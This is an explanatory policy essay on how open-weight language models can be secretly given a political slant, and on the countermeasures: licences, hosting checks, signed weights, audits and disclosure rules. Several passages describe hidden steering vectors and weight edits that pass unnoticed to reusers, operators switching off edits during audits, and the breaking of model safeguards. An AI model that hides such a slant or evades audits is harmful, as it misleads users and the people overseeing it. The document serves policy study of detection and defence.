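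A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped write, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai released the weights last. Even so, Anthropic later argued that the freely available model posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary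 of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

In the early stages, the developer could see a model's ordinary political lean in its answers to real users. Edits become possible only when people get the weights, so the early stages would reveal less about them. Casper and colleagues discuss partial releases that would prevent some edits, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers or tying it to approved hardware. The first makes a model slower, and the second requires specialised equipment. Both would also restrict honest researchers.

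Withholding a model entirely would prevent misuse of only that model. Llama 3.1 8B and its many copies would remain available, and they are already good enough to write partisan text. Restrictions in one country would also have limited effect. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. China's government hasn't settled on a policy. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for ensuring "security and controllability".

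### Licences and hosting sites

Licence terms are easy for a developer to write, but enforcing them requires someone to notice a breach and act on it. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 forbid using it to create disinformation or passing off its output as human writing. If CopyCop uses a Llama model, as Recorded Future believes, its fake newspapers break those terms, but a network with Russian state support has little reason to comply. Other developers set no such limits. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and that licence doesn't restrict how people use the model.

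A licence has more effect on operators who have a reputation and assets to protect. Even then, a clause against "political bias" would prohibit a party's openly partisan chatbot and a researcher's matched left-wing and right-wing models. A clause against deceiving users about a deliberate slant would be narrower. But Tse and colleagues warn that copies of a model re-uploaded under another name don't reliably keep the original's restrictions, so this clause could still be lost. ADL wants companies to explain how they will enforce their rules on people who use open models, but doesn't say how a company could enforce them when a model runs on someone else's computer.

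Hosting sites can do more because many people get altered models from them. A site could ask uploaders to name the original model and declare any deliberate political slant, then show both on the download page. This would take little work and would suit people like Rozado, who announced what his models were for. It would also help developers avoid building a slanted model into a product by accident. But uploaders who wanted to hide a slant could choose not to declare it.

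Automatic checks could find some of these, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a site checks 3,000 altered versions of a popular model, of which 30 have a hidden slant. A test that catches 80% of the slanted models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 24 slanted models and about 149 others. About six in seven flagged models would have no hidden slant, so people would have to examine each one. Sites already struggle with clearer cases. Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar platforms can't reliably identify and remove models that break their content rules.

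Removing models from hosting platforms makes the most sense for those made to produce terrorist propaganda or threats, and the least for partisan ones, since partisanship is legal in most democracies. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan, for instance, stopped only new downloads.

### Signed weights and a record of changes

A developer can digitally sign a weight file. Software computes a checksum of the file and encodes it with the developer's secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. Someone who fine-tunes the model could sign the new version and attach a statement of what they changed. If everyone did this, a downloader could trace a model through its signed versions back to the original.

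Signing takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but it proves only who made a statement. An editor who gave a model a political slant could still sign a false statement that it was "trained on French news". Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove that a model went through a particular training process. These would make false statements harder to pass off, but they take far more computing than a signature.

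Operators who want to stay hidden could publish an unsigned file. A missing signature would be suspicious only if most honest developers signed their models. Other methods, such as hidden marks in the weights or tests to infer which model another was built from, don't depend on the honesty of the person who modified the model. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat these methods with some effort, but they make anonymous misuse harder.

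A valid signature could falsely reassure people that a model has not been steered, because runtime edits leave the signed file unchanged. Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they have loaded. The report could cover the steering code as well as the weights, but only if the operator bought suitable hardware and let outsiders inspect the software. Private users have no reason to keep a record for anyone else, and requiring them to would do little for the public.

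### Disclosure and audits for public chatbots

The law could require operators of public chatbots to disclose which model they use and any deliberate attempt to change its politics, whether through a prompt, training or a runtime edit. This would add little burden for operators who already advertise a slant. Those who hide one would have to disclose it or make a false declaration. A false declaration would be easier to prove than the harmful manipulation that EU law requires regulators to show, because the proof would depend on what the operator did, not on how users reacted.

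There is some evidence that such notices would make a difference. Trials have found that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is biased or is meant to persuade them. ADL calls for clear disclaimers on all AI-generated output, especially on sensitive subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. But if every answer carried the same disclaimer, it wouldn't help users tell a slanted chatbot from a balanced one. A more informative notice would be "The operator has instructed this chatbot to favour conservative positions", or "progressive positions" where that was the instruction.

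Declarations need checking. ADL wants independent and governmental audits of models for bias, hate and harassment. Its evidence comes from a study, which it describes as exploratory, in which it prompted unaltered models. The study shows that models give harmful answers, but not that audits would find hidden edits. The detection studies give better guidance. In them, auditors do much better when they can compare an altered model with the original than when they can only chat with it, so auditors should have access to the weights, the system prompt and the running software. An operator could switch off an edit for a scheduled visit, so auditors would also need to compare their results with answers collected by people posing as ordinary users.

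Audits of this kind are expensive, and operators would worry about exposing trade secrets. They could reasonably be reserved for services with many users, because a slanted model's influence depends more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is. EU law similarly places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A hobbyist's chatbot would then need only a notice, and a private user would have no obligations.

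Governments can also ask for evidence when they buy a system. ADL wants them to vet open models used in government and monitor them continuously. Hossain similarly argues in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that public bodies should assess models more rigorously before buying them. A purchasing rule wouldn't affect CopyCop, but it could keep a secretly slanted assistant out of a tax office or school.

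### Fake accounts and undeclared advertising

Social media platforms can act against deceptive behaviour without knowing which model wrote the text. They can look for accounts that share servers, register together, post the same links within minutes of each other or pretend to be in another country. These signs would be the same if CopyCop changed models or hired human writers. Investigators can also trace the funding, which led governments to sanction some of the people and organisations involved.

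CopyCop kept creating websites despite exposure and sanctions, but it struggled to find readers for much of what it published. Limiting distribution therefore looks more promising than trying to control every model that could write such stories.

The burden falls mostly on platforms and on real activists whom platforms mistake for a network of fake accounts. Members of a union or church, for example, may post the same message on the same day because a leader asked them to. A fair rule would penalise false identities and hidden payment rather than coordination alone, and would allow appeals.

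Advertising rules can require sponsors to identify themselves, no matter who or what wrote the message, but this requirement can have unwanted effects. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in response to a new regulation that they called unworkable. That made it harder for hidden operators to buy an audience, but it also took a cheap channel away from small parties that were willing to follow the rules. Private users can still post a model's arguments as their own, and detecting an undeclared payment to one of them usually requires a leak or financial records.

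### The case for open weights

Almost all the research on ideology inside language models depends on open weights. With only a chat window, Kim and colleagues could not have probed attention heads, and Tam could not have pushed activations toward the political left or right. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research on models' inner workings. Audits that compare a suspect model with its original also depend on open weights. Sirisha Rambhatla, a member of the *TamperBench* team, says that open models "remain essential to AI research and accountability", even though the team broke the safeguards on every model it tested.

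Openness can also limit political control by a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If three companies supplied every chatbot, a hidden slant in one could reach a large share of voters. With open weights, people who distrust those companies can inspect an alternative or make their own.

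Much of the AI industry has taken this side, for commercial as well as public reasons. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies, argues that open models increase competition and let more people find flaws. It concedes that altered versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but opposes a ban. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

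Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the letter but also opposes a ban. It disputes the letter's claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and wants testing to determine whether a given open model adds risk. It is most concerned that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US, whether or not they release the weights. It also fears that open models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, where one success could be catastrophic. Political persuasion has small effects on each person, and rivals can respond, so the case for restricting models on that ground is weaker.

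Nobody can recall model weights once they are released, which is a reason for caution before a release but weakens the case for a ban afterwards. A law against possessing Llama 3.1 would take the model away from universities and businesses, while CopyCop would still have its copy.

### What do edits add?

The usual measure of such risks is how much a release adds to the harm people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on this approach, called marginal risk. In OpenAI's tests, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored only slightly below the company's best closed model on biological know-how, but other open models already did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Releasing it therefore added less risk than its score alone would suggest.

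The same reasoning applies to political edits. Someone who wants slanted text can prompt an unaltered model or pay people to write it:

| | Prompting | Editing activations or weights | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to start | Almost nothing | Examples, computing, and trial and error | Recruiting and managing staff |
| Cost of each extra text | Very low | Very low | A writer's time |
| Main weakness | Some models refuse or play the role badly | Contradictions, refusals and wrong-way shifts | Slow and expensive |
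| Likely source of exposure | A leaked prompt | Odd answers, or comparison with the original | Staff or payment records |
| Can pass unnoticed to people who reuse the model | No | Yes, if stored in the weights | No |

Edits seem to add little to the content a model can produce. Prompts already produce partisan arguments on either side, often more coherently than edits do, and propagandists wrote such arguments long before language models existed. Llama 3.1 8B was fairly persuasive with only a prompt, and there is no evidence that an edited version would be more so.

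Defenders of stricter rules can reply that reduced effort and concealment matter even when the arguments are old. A person who takes ten minutes to write a post would need about 1,700 hours to write 10,000 of them, while a model could do it in an afternoon. That difference matters, but prompting saves just as much time. It is therefore a reason to act against fake accounts, whatever tools they use, rather than to single out edits.

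A stronger argument is that steering is easier to conceal than a system prompt. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, but they can't get it to reveal a steering vector. People can also spread an edit in the weights without knowing about it. If someone released a popular medical or customer-service model with a slight political lean, every product that used it could inherit the lean. Ordinary fine-tuning creates the same danger, so rules aimed only at activation edits would miss much of it.

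The comparison also depends on its baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each of ten releases made some harm 3% more likely than the one before, each would look harmless, but together they would make it 34% more likely. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the total increase in risk as well as the latest one. No one has measured either for political slant. A useful study would give the same operators a prompted model and an edited one, then compare the cost, quality and detectability of what they produced.

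### Who decides what is neutral?

Some proposals go beyond disclosure and call for models to be politically neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, partly because what looks neutral from one political or cultural position looks biased from another. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) connects this to an older argument by the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A chatbot designed to favour no side could still help one, for example by giving accurate figures on crime or climate change that undermine the other side's claims.

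The free-expression objection is that an official standard would let a government decide which opinions count as bias. For example, a conservative government could classify arguments for diversity programmes as ideology, or a progressive one could classify arguments for lower immigration as prejudice. The US order on federal purchasing, the Missouri attorney general's threats over answers about Donald Trump and China's content rules show that this risk is real. People who want a partisan chatbot also have an interest in being free to make and use one.

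The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* proposes eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views and being open about a slant. These conflict in practice. A model that refuses to discuss abortion favours no side but helps no one understand the debate. If a model presents "reasonable" views instead, someone has to decide which views qualify. The eight methods are therefore useful as options for developers, but hard to turn into a single legal test.

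A narrower rule could require operators to disclose any slant they deliberately added, without judging whether it is good or bad. Officials wouldn't have to locate the political centre, because operators know what they did. US courts might still reject the rule in some cases because it compels speech. It would also miss slants that developers didn't intend, which could include ordinary models' left lean on many questionnaires and views that a model picked up from its training text.

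Governments could also leave judgments of neutrality to several competing auditors that publish their questions and scoring. A conservative group and a progressive one could test the same chatbot, and users could see where their results agreed. Because the scores would carry no legal penalty, no single definition of neutrality would bind everyone. The last of the eight approximations goes further and relies on a variety of models with different leanings, so that the market as a whole is more balanced than any product in it. Open weights make that variety easier to achieve, but people can offset one chatbot's slant with another's only if they know about the slant.
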